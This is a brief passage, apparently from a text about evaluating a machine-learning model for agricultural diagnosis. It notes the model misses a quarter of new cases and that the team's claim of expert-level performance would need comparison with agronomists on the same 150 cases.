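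Even then, the model gets a quarter of the new cases wrong. The team called the model an expert, and to test that claim, the team would have to give the same 150 cases to some agronomists.
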